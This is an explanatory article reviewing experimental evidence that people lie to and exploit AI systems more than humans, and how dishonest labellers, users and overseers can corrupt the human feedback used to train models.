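# Human dishonesty toward AI systems and its effect on feedback data

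## What counts as dishonesty toward an AI system?

Human dishonesty toward AI systems includes lying to machines, breaking promises made to them, and giving them false information when they depend on people for the truth. Researchers usually study it alongside a related behaviour, selfishly exploiting machines that cooperate. Most of the evidence comes from economists and psychologists, who pay people to report coin tosses or play simple games in which the other party is sometimes a computer and sometimes a person. Dishonesty also matters to AI developers because they train and evaluate their systems on human feedback, which includes ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations.

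### The refund chatbot

Suppose a customer receives a parcel, then tells the shop's refund chatbot that it never came and gets the money back. This kind of fraud predates chatbots. Sardine, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, lists the "did not receive" claim among the most common refund frauds and notes that merchants often pay quickly to keep customers happy, especially when a delivery dispute is hard to verify. When the claim goes to a chatbot, it may never reach an employee, in which case it is unclear whom the customer has deceived.

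Under the traditional philosophical definition, the customer has not lied to the chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks that definition into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Someone who thinks a robot is not a person cannot meet the third condition by talking to it. The entry does allow that a person can lie to other people through a machine, as when someone types false answers into a bank's cash machine. On this reading, the customer lied to the shop through the chatbot.

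That answer is a little awkward when nobody at the shop reads the conversation. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 avoids this problem. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, a false representation can count as made once a person submits it to any system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human involvement. The example given is entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. The offence requires dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause loss, but the gain need not happen. The offence also doesn't require anyone to be deceived. When someone misuses a credit card, it doesn't matter whether the merchant believes the card belongs to that person.

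A lie told to an AI system can harm someone other than the system's owner. An article in The Conversation describes chatbots that ask patients on a hospital waiting list whether their symptoms have worsened. A patient whose symptoms are unchanged might say yes in the hope of moving up. According to the article, people probably can't deceive a chatbot, since it has no mind to mislead, but the false answer would still move another patient down the list.

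### Lies, broken promises, exploitation and false feedback

Experimenters use "lying to a machine" more loosely than philosophers do. They mean giving a machine a statement that one believes to be false, so that it will respond as though the statement were true. This definition doesn't require the addressee to be a person, but it keeps the requirement about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates that requirement with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by saying that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner still lied, because he believed his statement was false. A customer who tells a chatbot that a parcel is lost, not knowing that a neighbour took it in, says something false without lying.

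A person can break a promise without ever having lied, if they meant it when they made it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated game for money, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and let some chat with their partner first. A participant could type "I'll cooperate" and then choose the selfish option, and it would be unclear from the record of the game whether they had ever meant to cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos compared what players wrote with what they did next, and found that 94 to 98 per cent of conditional commitments to cooperate were kept. That figure combines the AI's messages with the participants' own, so it is weak evidence of how honest the humans were.

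People can exploit a machine's cooperation without deceiving it. In the version of the game without chat, participants could not tell the AI anything, and they still chose the selfish option in about half the rounds. Some people may consider that unfair, but it involved no deception. It may not even have been exploitation, because a player who expects the partner to act selfishly may do the same out of caution. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, therefore looked at what people expected of their partner as well as what they did. In the strict sense, algorithm exploitation means acting selfishly toward a machine that one expects to cooperate, and doing so more often than toward a person one also expects to cooperate. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe the underlying idea as unequal obligation, meaning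 that people may count on an artificial partner's cooperation while feeling less bound to return it. The broader term "machine penalty" covers any case in which people cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same situation, whatever they expect of their partner.

Feedback is false when it does not report what the person giving it believes or observed. For example, a labeller, someone a firm pays to produce human feedback, might compare two answers about the dose of a medicine and mark the second as better. If the labeller misread a number, that is an honest error. If the labeller thinks a short answer serves patients better than a thorough one, and a colleague thinks the opposite, they sincerely disagree and both are giving true feedback. The feedback is false if the labeller clicked without reading in order to finish sooner. It is also false if the labeller read both answers,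 preferred the first, and marked the second to push the system toward a favoured drug. This kind of steering is called strategic misreporting.

All of these labellers leave the same entry in the data, so false feedback is hard to count. This is a reason to doubt any estimate that treats every disagreement between labellers as carelessness or every odd label as malice. False feedback also includes more than lying. The labeller who clicked without reading has no view about which answer is better, and so does not believe the label to be false. Their feedback is still false, even if they happen to click on the better answer and the label is correct.

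### How experiments detect cheating

People who lie usually don't admit it, so researchers need a task in which lying earns money and the truth is known at least on average. In a private-report task, a person tosses a coin or rolls a die that nobody else can see, reports the result, and is paid according to the report. *To Cheat or Not To Cheat*, a study of genes and dishonesty, used a common form of this task. Participants rolled a die under a cup, memorised the number, then rolled twice more so that even someone who later lifted the cup could not see the first roll. Their pay depended on the number they reported for the first roll.

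*Beyond attention*, a study of the drug methylphenidate, used a longer version with 25 rolls. Before each roll, the computer announced which half of the numbers would win £1. Honest participants should report wins about half the time. If one person reports 18 wins, that doesn't prove cheating, because about two honest people in a hundred would get 18 or more by luck. Across 100 people and 2,500 rolls, however, luck rarely moves the share of wins by more than two percentage points. If the group reports 60 per cent wins, somebody is cheating. About half the rolls were losers, so people reported about a fifth of those as wins, but the total doesn't show which people did so.

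People in these tasks usually cheat less than they could. In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, participants could claim up to 50 cents, and honest reports would have averaged 25. On average, participants left 42 per cent of the maximum unclaimed in a coin-toss study and 31 per cent in a die-roll study, so they claimed about 29 and 35 cents. These averages could come from many people exaggerating a little or from a few people lying outright. To tell these apart, some researchers no longer keep the outcome private. In *Gender Differences in Individual Dishonesty Profiles*, participants rolled a virtual die on their phones, and the researchers could compare each report with the real roll.

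A cheaper method is to describe a situation and ask what would happen in it. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo used this method in *No one is watching* (2026) to study a case similar to the refund case. They told 94 people about Sam, whose lost luggage was worth £500 and whose airline would pay up to £1,500 without proof, and asked how much Sam would claim. The average guess was £807 when an AI agent handled the claim and £726 when a human employee did. Because the answers concern an invented traveller, they are evidence of what people think others would do. Private reports with real pay are better evidence of what people do themselves.

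### Reading a social dilemma

The other main tool is the social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, the usual word for the selfish choice. Anwar and Georgalos used these payoffs, in points worth eight pence each:

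| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | participant 30, partner 30 | participant 0, partner 37 |
| **Participant defects** | participant 37, partner 0 | participant 17, partner 17 |

If the partner cooperates, the participant earns 37 by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the participant earns 17 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does. But the same is true for the partner, and if both defect, they get 17 each instead of the 30 each they would have earned by cooperating.

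Repeated play changes which strategy earns the most. In this experiment each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner who answers the first defection by defecting for the rest of the game, steady cooperation earns an average of 150 points (five times 30), while defecting from the start earns 105 (37 once, then 17 for four rounds). Against a partner who always cooperates, steady defection earns 185. A selfish player can therefore earn more against a very forgiving machine than against one that retaliates. If people treat machines and humans differently, the reason may be partly how the partner plays and not only whether it is a machine. Good experiments account for this by holding the partner's behaviour fixed, using a single round, or measuring players' expectations.

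Experiments in which people privately report an outcome, such as a coin toss, can detect lying, but the liar has no partner whose cooperation they exploit. Social dilemma games without chat can show selfishness but not lying. Participants in these experiments do not judge an AI system's output, so neither type measures false feedback. Applying the results to training data is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how closely tasks like reporting a coin toss resemble a labeller's work.

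### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers rely on feedback because nobody has written a full definition of a good answer. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a review, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." A common method of training a model on that behaviour has four steps.

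1. People write demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them.
2. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. The developer collects many such comparisons.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. It assigns each answer a number, called a reward.
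4. The first model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

After the third step the reward model stands in for the labellers, and it can score far more answers than any group of people could read. Step three usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

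P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers will choose A in about 73 comparisons out of 100 and B in the other 27. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so training treats a false label the same way as an honest minority opinion.

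A person can be dishonest at several points around this process. The refund customer lied in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Suppose the customer, pleased with the money, then clicks the thumbs-up button. That click is user feedback, which is unpaid and comes from people using a deployed system. The rating is honest, because the customer did like the answer, but if the shop trains the chatbot on it, the chatbot is rewarded for accepting a lie.

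In a rating, the falsehood is the label itself, as with the labeller who never read the two answers. In a demonstration, a labeller might paste in text from another chatbot and present it as their own careful work, and the model in training would then imitate that text. Test scenarios are different because deception is often their purpose. Red-teaming means deliberately provoking an AI system into bad behaviour to find its faults. For example, a tester may tell a model that it is handling a real company's email when no such company exists. A tester who regards the model as a non-person is not lying to it on the traditional definition, but that does not settle whether the practice is wrong.

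An overseer is a person who instructs, checks, approves or corrects an AI system's work. The overseer may have to confirm a payment or a change to a program before the system carries it out. By clicking "approve", the overseer also reports to the firm that somebody looked. An overseer who approves a 400-line change without opening it makes a false report, even if every line of the change is sound.

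## Do people lie to machines more than to people?

People probably lie more to machines than to people when they can gain from the lie and nobody can check it. In the two most informative experiments, participants privately saw an outcome, reported it to either a person or a machine, and were paid according to their report. In both, they were most honest with a person who was clearly present. But the results differ for online forms, and neither experiment used a modern language model. Evidence about newer AI systems comes mainly from a board game and from surveys in which people imagine being a customer.

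### Ten coin tosses

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home. A table showed whether heads or tails would win on each toss. Students wrote the outcomes on paper and reported them when they felt ready. Each reported win earned two Swiss francs, so a student who claimed ten wins received 20 francs (about $20) for about 15 minutes' work. The researchers promised not to ask any questions about the results.

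The groups differed only in how students reported their results. In autumn 2013, some students read their results to an experimenter over Skype with the video off, some typed them to an experimenter in a Skype chat, and some entered them in an online form. A year later, the researchers repeated the call and the form with new students and added an automated line that played recordings of the experimenters asking for the results. This tested whether a human voice is enough to affect what students report or whether a human has to be there.

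About half of all tosses lose, so the share of losing tosses that a group misreports as wins is:

cheating rate = (reported share of wins − 0.5) / 0.5

Over both years, students who used the form reported wins on about 61.7 per cent of their tosses, 11.7 points more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. If nobody reported a win as a loss, they reported 23.4 per cent of their losses as wins (0.117/0.5). The rate for the call was 7.6 per cent.

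| Year | Students reported to | Students | Reported wins | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | a person, by call | 85 | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| 2013 | a person, by text chat | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| 2013 | an online form | 86 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| 2014 | a person, by call | 67 | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| 2014 | a recorded voice | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| 2014 | an online form | 75 | 61.3% | 22.6% |

Maréchal and colleagues conclude that people cheat about three times as much with a machine as with a person. The gap is more certain than the ratio. In the 2013 calls, the 95 per cent confidence interval for reported wins ran from 50 to 57 per cent, which corresponds to a cheating rate between zero and 14 per cent. Dividing by a rate so close to zero makes the ratio unstable. The threefold figure also compares people who spoke with people who typed. The cheating rate was about twice as high with the form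 as with the person when both groups typed, and about two and a half times as high with the recording when both groups spoke.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers simulated the 2013 experiment 10,000 times, and only six runs produced a difference between call and form as large as the real one. But the amounts of money were small, with the average student taking about 1.60 francs more through the form than on the call.

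Large claims account for most of the difference. By luck alone, 5.5 per cent of people would get eight or more wins. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4 per cent claimed that many, compared with 20.9 per cent of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins were about equally common in both groups, and more common than luck would produce. Students were willing to exaggerate a little to a person, but more of them told obvious lies to a machine, which would make sense if they worried about looking dishonest to a person.

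Two earlier experiments, by Abeler and colleagues (2014) and Conrads and Lotz (2015), found no significant difference in honesty between reports by telephone and reports by computer. Maréchal and colleagues object that both studies changed two things at once, because reporting by computer removed the human listener and also replaced speech with text. The objection is fair, but their own comparison of call and form changed both things too and still showed a large gap, so the objection doesn't explain why the earlier studies found none.

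The main limitation of the Zurich experiment is its age. The journal version (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2021) appeared seven years after the second round of data collection. The machines were a form and a recording, and could not hold a conversation, express doubt or ask what happened. A system that can do these things might make people more careful, or it might make no difference.

### Likely cheaters chose the form

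A follow-up experiment with 380 new participants tested whether dishonest people seek out machines. Everyone first reported ten coin tosses through an online form. They then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report these results by form or by calling an experimenter. About half (50.5 per cent) chose to call.

People who had claimed many wins in the first round were more likely to choose the form. Each claimed win above five raised the likelihood by about 5.9 percentage points, so someone who had claimed nine wins was roughly 24 points more likely to choose it than someone who had claimed five. Some of these people had been lucky rather than cheated, which probably makes the link between cheating and choosing the form look weaker than it is.

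This complicates any comparison between a firm's chatbot and its call centre. If a shop finds twice as many false refund claims through its chatbot as through its call centre, the chatbot may have made customers less honest, or dishonest customers may have picked the chatbot. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could use dishonest customers' tendency to pick machines to decide whose claims to audit. They also warn that offering a machine could attract dishonest customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

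Talking to a person didn't guarantee honesty either. The researchers invited only a quarter of participants to report the second set of tosses, and 88 did. Those who had chosen the call claimed wins on 59.7 per cent of tosses, which gives a cheating rate of about 19 per cent, close to the rate for the recorded voice in the main experiment. The researchers suggest that honest people may have been more likely to drop out, since they stood to earn less, or that people cheat more after doing the task once, but with so few participants it is hard to tell whether either explanation is right.

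### A chatbot in place of the form

Biener and Waeber (2024), in *Would I lie to you?*, tested people's honesty toward a chatbot. The 381 participants answered health questions online, and their pay depended on a random number from 0 to 9 that they reported in a text chat. They took the number from the decimal places of a stock index they looked up themselves, so the researchers could not check any single report. Honest reports would average 4.5.

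Half of the participants chatted with a person and half with a chatbot. For half of each group, the partner showed signs of agency, here meaning the ability to act, plan and exercise self-control. Biener and Waeber published the averages in a German summary for the St.Galler Trendmonitor (2023).

These results can be compared with the coin tosses by calculating what share of the possible overclaim people took. The cheating rate in the coin tosses already measures this, because an honest tosser expects ten francs on average and could claim at most ten more. Here the honest average is 4.5 and the maximum is 9, so people could overclaim by at most 4.5 on average. Participants who chatted with a plain chatbot reported 6.86 on average, so they took (6.86 − 4.5)/4.5, or about 52 per cent, of the possible overclaim.

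| Participants reported to | Average number reported | Share of possible overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| a person who showed agency | 5.87 | 30% |
| a person who did not | 6.55 | 46% |
| a chatbot that showed agency | 6.72 | 49% |
| a chatbot that did not | 6.86 | 52% |

Signs of agency made people significantly more honest with a human partner but not with a chatbot. When the partner showed no agency, people were about as honest with a chatbot as with a human. The presence of a person in a text chat may therefore have little effect on honesty if participants see no sign of someone thinking and deciding. Similarly, making a machine more human-like with a recorded voice in Zurich did not make people more honest.

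Biener and Waeber estimate in their summary that replacing people with chatbots would add about $7 billion a year in fraudulent claims to the US insurance market outside health. That figure is shaky. They seem to have taken an FBI estimate of over $40 billion in existing fraud and applied 17 per cent to it, the amount by which reports to the plain chatbot exceeded reports to the person who showed agency. But that 17 per cent is an increase in the whole reported number, including the honest part. The dishonest part, the excess over 4.5, rose by about 72 per cent. Insurers also check claims, whereas nobody could check these reports.

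*Man vs. Machine* (Biener and Waeber, 2020) described the main result two years before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot was not a modern one.

### Are people honest with online forms?

In an additional experiment, Biener and Waeber found that people could be as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a person. But students in Zurich cheated about twice as much on a form as in such a chat. The conflict has at least four possible explanations.

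One possible explanation is that people find it easier to lie in a conversation with a machine than on a plain form. If so, the Zurich students should have cheated more with the recorded voice, which at least asked them for their results, than with the form. They reported wins on 60.1 per cent of tosses to the recording and 61.3 per cent on the form, so this explanation looks weak.

Perhaps the human chats differed between the studies. Before the Zurich students typed their results in 2013, the experimenter had welcomed them over Skype, so they had heard the voice of the person who would read their messages. Many of Biener and Waeber's participants chatted with someone who gave no such sign of being human, and they overclaimed almost as much as those who chatted with a bot. If the form matched only that level of honesty, then the human chat was not very effective, and the form did not make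 people especially honest.

Anonymity may also matter. The Zurich experimenters knew every student's name and email address, while Biener and Waeber's participants were anonymous. This could explain why cheating was so much higher overall in the chatbot experiment. Even its most honest group overclaimed by 30 per cent of the maximum possible, more than any group in the main Zurich experiment. A human partner may have less influence over people who know that nobody can identify them.

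The last possibility is that the samples differed. Biener and Waeber tested the form in a separate experiment, and honesty varies between groups even on the same task. The Zurich form produced cheating rates of 24.0 and 22.6 per cent in the main experiment, but about 17 per cent in the first round of the follow-up.

The difference between the human chats seems the most convincing explanation because it also accounts for the effect of agency. To test it properly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a form, a chatbot, a stranger, or someone they had already met.

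### Language models

There seems to be no published study since 2024 in which people reported a private coin toss or die roll, for pay, to either a language model or a person, so there are apparently no direct replications, including any with null results.

The closest evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and often betray each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes games between experienced human players and Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play it using a language model. The human players marked the messages in which they deliberately lied, recording 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to other humans.

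Players lied in about 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2.0 per cent of their messages to humans, a ratio of about 2.7 to one. The paper instead gives the lies to each as a share of all 7,395 messages that the humans sent, which comes to 3.7 and 0.6 per cent. The ratio between those figures is higher, about six to one, because players wrote to Cicero much more often than to each other. Only 2,276 messages went from one human to another, which leaves about 5,119 for Cicero.

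That is similar to the ratio in the coin-toss experiment, but this may be a coincidence. Lying is an accepted part of Diplomacy. The players also labelled their own lies, and some may have been more willing to admit lying to a machine. The researchers suggest that players lied to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. That could be a sensible strategy in a long game, where a human who discovers a lie has time to take revenge. It would not be a reason for coin-tossers to lie more to a machine if they never expect to meet the experimenter again.

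### Imagined customers

Most research on customers and AI agents asks people what they would do. Espartel and colleagues followed their lost-luggage question with a story about a customer who buys a £1,000 computer using a voucher for 10 per cent off, but the system deducts 30 per cent by mistake. Participants rated their intention to keep the extra £200. Among 128 people, the average was 5.41 out of 7 when an AI agent handled the purchase and 4.74 when an employee did. In a repeat with 241 people, the averages were 6.56 and 5.87.

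These results are weaker than they look. In the luggage study and the two computer studies, the p-values for the main comparison were 0.042, 0.048 and 0.034, all just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. A strong effect would normally produce some much smaller values. The repeat study also contains an error somewhere. The paper reports an average of 6.56 with a standard deviation of 2.53, but answers on a scale from 1 to 7 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 1.6.

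People may also exaggerate when they predict dishonesty. Maréchal and colleagues described their coin-toss experiment to 156 people online and offered a bonus for accurate guesses. The guessers expected students to claim 7.3 wins out of ten to the recorded voice and 5.9 to a person. The real averages were about 6.0 and 5.4. The guessers were right about the direction but predicted more than twice the actual gap. If the same is true of imagined refunds, surveys can show that people expect more dishonesty toward AI agents, but not how much there is.

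People don't always behave less honestly toward machines than toward other people. Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi summarise earlier experiments in restaurants, shops and hotels in *Robots with hearts*. Giroux and colleagues (2022) found that customers were less likely to point out a billing error at an AI checkout than at a human one. Liu and colleagues (2023) found more unethical behaviour toward robots than toward humans when the service had included the customer, but the reverse when it had excluded the customer. A customer who feels insulted by a person may want to get even, and so treat that person worse than they would treat a machine.

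### Embarrassing facts

People lie for money, but they also hide things they are ashamed of, and they might hide less from a machine. A patient who would not tell a nurse how much they drink might tell a computer because it can't react with shock.

Kim and colleagues (2022) found some support for this. Bhoumik and colleagues report that people preferred to share sensitive information with an AI because they saw it as unable to judge them. Their experiments included a medical diagnosis and a casual conversation in mental health counselling. But people who prefer to tell a machine something may still not tell it the truth.

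A smaller experiment gave the opposite result. Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults chat with two identical bots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam (described in Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). People wrote more to Sam and felt they had disclosed more, even though most suspected that both were bots. Laban said this matched previous work, in which people tended to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot when meeting them for the first time.

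This is weak evidence about shame because the bots asked about health, work, social life and personal goals, which most people can discuss without embarrassment. The researchers also counted words, and a long answer can leave out the one fact that matters. The result shows that people may talk more with a partner who has a human name, but not that they are more truthful.

Maréchal and colleagues mention a diary study by Hancock and colleagues (2004) in which people reported being twice as likely to lie in face-to-face conversation as by email. Both kinds of lie were told to people, so the study is not direct evidence about lying to machines. It suggests that closer human contact can increase lying, perhaps because many everyday lies are meant to make a good impression.

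Together with the coin-toss results, this suggests that people may be less honest with machines when they can gain by lying, but more honest when shame would otherwise keep them from telling the truth. Both effects could arise because people care less about the impression they make on a machine, so they have less reason to avoid an obvious lie and less reason to hide an embarrassing fact.

Suppose a hospital chatbot asks patients how much they drink and how bad their pain is, and patients in more pain get treated sooner. The hypothesis predicts that the chatbot will get more accurate answers about drinking than a nurse would, and more exaggerated answers about pain. The prediction is less clear for a smoker applying for life insurance, who has a financial reason to lie and may also feel ashamed, because the hypothesis includes no claim about which matters more.

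So far the evidence on lying for money is much better than the evidence on lying out of shame. In the coin-toss experiments, people could earn money by lying, and researchers knew what average to expect from honest reports. The disclosure studies measured only preferences or word counts. A fair test would randomly assign people to tell either a person or a machine about something embarrassing, such as a missed payment or a failed exam. It would then check their answers against records, because more confessions don't prove greater honesty.

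### Outside the laboratory

Some evidence suggests that cheating in the laboratory relates to behaviour outside it. Maréchal and colleagues cite studies in which people who claimed more wins in coin-toss tasks, or variations of them, were also more likely to break prison rules, misbehave at school or travel without a ticket. But these studies don't show that the gap between how much people cheat with humans and with machines is the same size in both settings.

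Field evidence on whether people lie more to machines than to people is limited. Laudenbach and colleagues (2018) found that bank loan customers who received a personal call from their bank agent were less likely to default than those who only got a letter. Maréchal and colleagues treat this as support for the importance of human contact, but someone can default without lying, and a letter is not much like a chatbot. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* combines one field study with four experiments based on imagined situations. Its main finding is that customers behave less ethically toward an AI agent in the role of a servant than toward one in the role of a partner. Both agents are AI systems, so this does not measure how customers would have treated a human.

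Companies already use chatbots in situations where customers can gain money by lying. The insurer Helvetia uses one called Clara to process claims, and the insurance start-up Lemonade uses one called Jim. Customers can also haggle with a shop's chatbot for a discount, which becomes lying if they invent a cheaper offer from a competitor.

Stories about customers who lie to chatbots show that a trick can work, but not how common it is. If a shop discovers 50 false refund claims made to its chatbot, that could be 50 out of 1,000 claims or 50 out of 100,000. The shop also doesn't know how many lies it missed, and successful liars have little reason to report themselves. People who trick a chatbot for fun are more likely to post about it online, so the best-known cases may be atypical.

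Dishonest customers may prefer machines, so even an accurate count of lies would not show whether the chatbot caused them. A shop could find out by randomly assigning refund claims to a chatbot or an employee, then investigating a random sample from each group with equal care. The difference in the share of false claims would be a fair estimate of how much the chatbot changes customers' honesty.

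## Do people exploit AI partners that cooperate?

People exploit cooperative AI partners in games played once, for money and without talking. In the clearest experiment, about three quarters of participants returned a favour from a person, but only a third returned the same favour from an AI. Little or no gap appears in some newer experiments, in which people could talk with a language model before choosing or played in a group that also included other people.

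### Returning a favour

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played a single game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI. In most of the games a point was worth two cents, and the maximum bonus was $2.

In the Trust game, which 403 people played, the first player can either stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either shares, which gives both players 70 points, or takes 100 points and leaves the first player with nothing. Cooperating is risky only for the first player, because the second player chooses after the partner has already cooperated. The second player decides only whether to give up 30 points so that the partner gets 70.

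When the first player was a person, 75 per cent of second players shared, compared with 34 per cent when the first player was an AI. The two groups had 73 and 77 people, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The AI's behaviour can't explain the gap, because all of these second players had received the same favour. In every game the researchers also programmed the AI to cooperate as often as people had with each other. They told participants truthfully that the partner was AI software, and most participants also read that its developers wanted it to respond to outcomes much as people do.

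In three other games, both players chose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the other player got nothing. In Chicken, mutual defection was the worst result and earned nothing, so a player who expected the partner to defect did better by cooperating, which still earned 20 points. In the Stag Hunt, players earned 100 each if both cooperated. A player who defected earned 50 whatever the partner did, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing.

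| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are much less certain than the one in the Trust game. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.028 and 0.025. Two-sided tests would have given about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Neither result would be convincing alone, but both are easier to believe because they agree with the stronger result from the Trust game.

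### Distrust and rivalry

Karpus and colleagues found algorithm exploitation in the strict sense, meaning that participants who expected their partner to cooperate were less likely to cooperate with an AI than with a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 71 per cent of these participants cooperated with a person and 54 per cent with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73 and 57 per cent. Expecting AIs to be selfish therefore does not fully explain the lower cooperation. Participants' predictions of their partner's choice also did not differ significantly between people and AIs in any game, and the largest difference, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, was seven points.

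The Trust game provides stronger evidence against distrust as a motive than any of the predictions do, because the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated.

People don't seem to exploit AI partners mainly to beat them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more money and also finishes ahead, so defection could reflect either greed or rivalry. In the Stag Hunt, the two motives favor different choices. A player who expects the partner to cooperate earns 100 points by cooperating and only 50 by defecting, but defecting leaves the partner with nothing. If people mainly wanted to finish ahead of the machine, many of them should have defected. But 80 per cent cooperated with the AI, which was not significantly different from the 86 per cent who cooperated with a person.

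This rules out a strong desire to win, but perhaps not a mild one. Beating the partner in the Stag Hunt cost a dollar, half the maximum bonus. Someone who would not give up a dollar to beat a machine might still enjoy beating it when defecting also earns more money, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Players in the Stag Hunt also showed a small sign of distrust towards AI. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 98 per cent cooperated with a person and 91 per cent with an AI. The researchers attribute the gap to lower confidence, since players who predicted cooperation were less sure of their prediction when the partner was an AI.

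People seem willing to cooperate with an AI when they stand to gain from it. First players in the Trust game, who would benefit if their partner shared, trusted the AI about as often as a person. When participants explained why they had cooperated, they were more likely to mention their own interests if the partner was an AI, and mutual interests if it was a person. People also cooperate less with members of other social groups, but usually for a different reason. Earlier research found that they do so because they expect less cooperation in return.

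Karpus and colleagues then repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI. They told some participants nothing about how it reasoned, and told others that its earnings would go to the institution it represented. In the Trust game, 422 new participants exploited the AI much as earlier participants had. In Chicken, which 214 people played, cooperation with the AI rose. The researchers attributed the rise partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Trust result is therefore fairly robust to how researchers describe the AI, but the Chicken result may not be.

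### Kindness and guilt

A second player in the Trust game could reason that the first player was not being kind. A first player who expects the partner to share will cooperate out of pure self-interest, because 70 points is better than 30. The researchers designed a game called Reciprocity to remove this excuse, and 326 people played it.

The participant moves first and can stop the game or continue. The partner then has the same choice, but can't earn more by continuing than by stopping, and may earn nothing by continuing. A partner who continues therefore takes a risk purely for the participant's benefit. Finally, the participant either splits the money, $1 each, or takes $2 and leaves the partner with nothing.

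Most participants began by continuing, 86 per cent with a person and 91 per cent with an AI. Continuing only makes sense for someone who expects the partner to be kind. When the partner was kind, 43 per cent of participants split the money with a person and 22 per cent with an AI. These percentages come from groups of 49 and 51 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

After each game, participants rated how they felt about the result. The starkest difference was in guilt. Among participants who had taken everything from a kind partner in the Reciprocity game, those with an AI partner felt significantly less guilty than those with a human partner (p = 0.0003).

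This comparison probably understates the difference in guilt. Only 28 people took everything from a person, and they were presumably less prone to guilt than the 21 who shared. The 40 people who took everything from an AI must have included some who would have shared with a person, yet this group reported less guilt. However, people rated their guilt after choosing, so the ratings don't show whether they exploited the AI because they expected to feel no guilt or decided afterwards that they had nothing to feel guilty about.

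### Playing more than once

*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared Prisoner's Dilemma games played once, where nobody can retaliate or lose a reputation, with games of a fixed number of rounds. Participants in the laboratory played either with other people or with an artificial agent that behaved like a person and acted on a person's behalf.

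People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person in the single games, but less likely to in the repeated games. Participants who said they expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to exploit the agent than a human partner, even though there was a person behind the agent.

The result for single games conflicts slightly with the Prisoner's Dilemma result of Karpus and colleagues, which was borderline. It doesn't conflict with the Trust game result, because the second player in that game knows what the partner has done, while a player in a single Prisoner's Dilemma has to guess. Over several rounds people find out whether a partner cooperates, and may then feel safer taking advantage of it. This would explain why exploitation appeared only in repeated games, but it is a guess about people's reasons.

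### Two decades of earlier experiments

A few experiments could be unrepresentative, so Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) combined 146 studies in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, yielding 468 comparisons of how people respond to artificial agents and to other people. They included a study only if the agent and the human partner had the same role and performed equally well.

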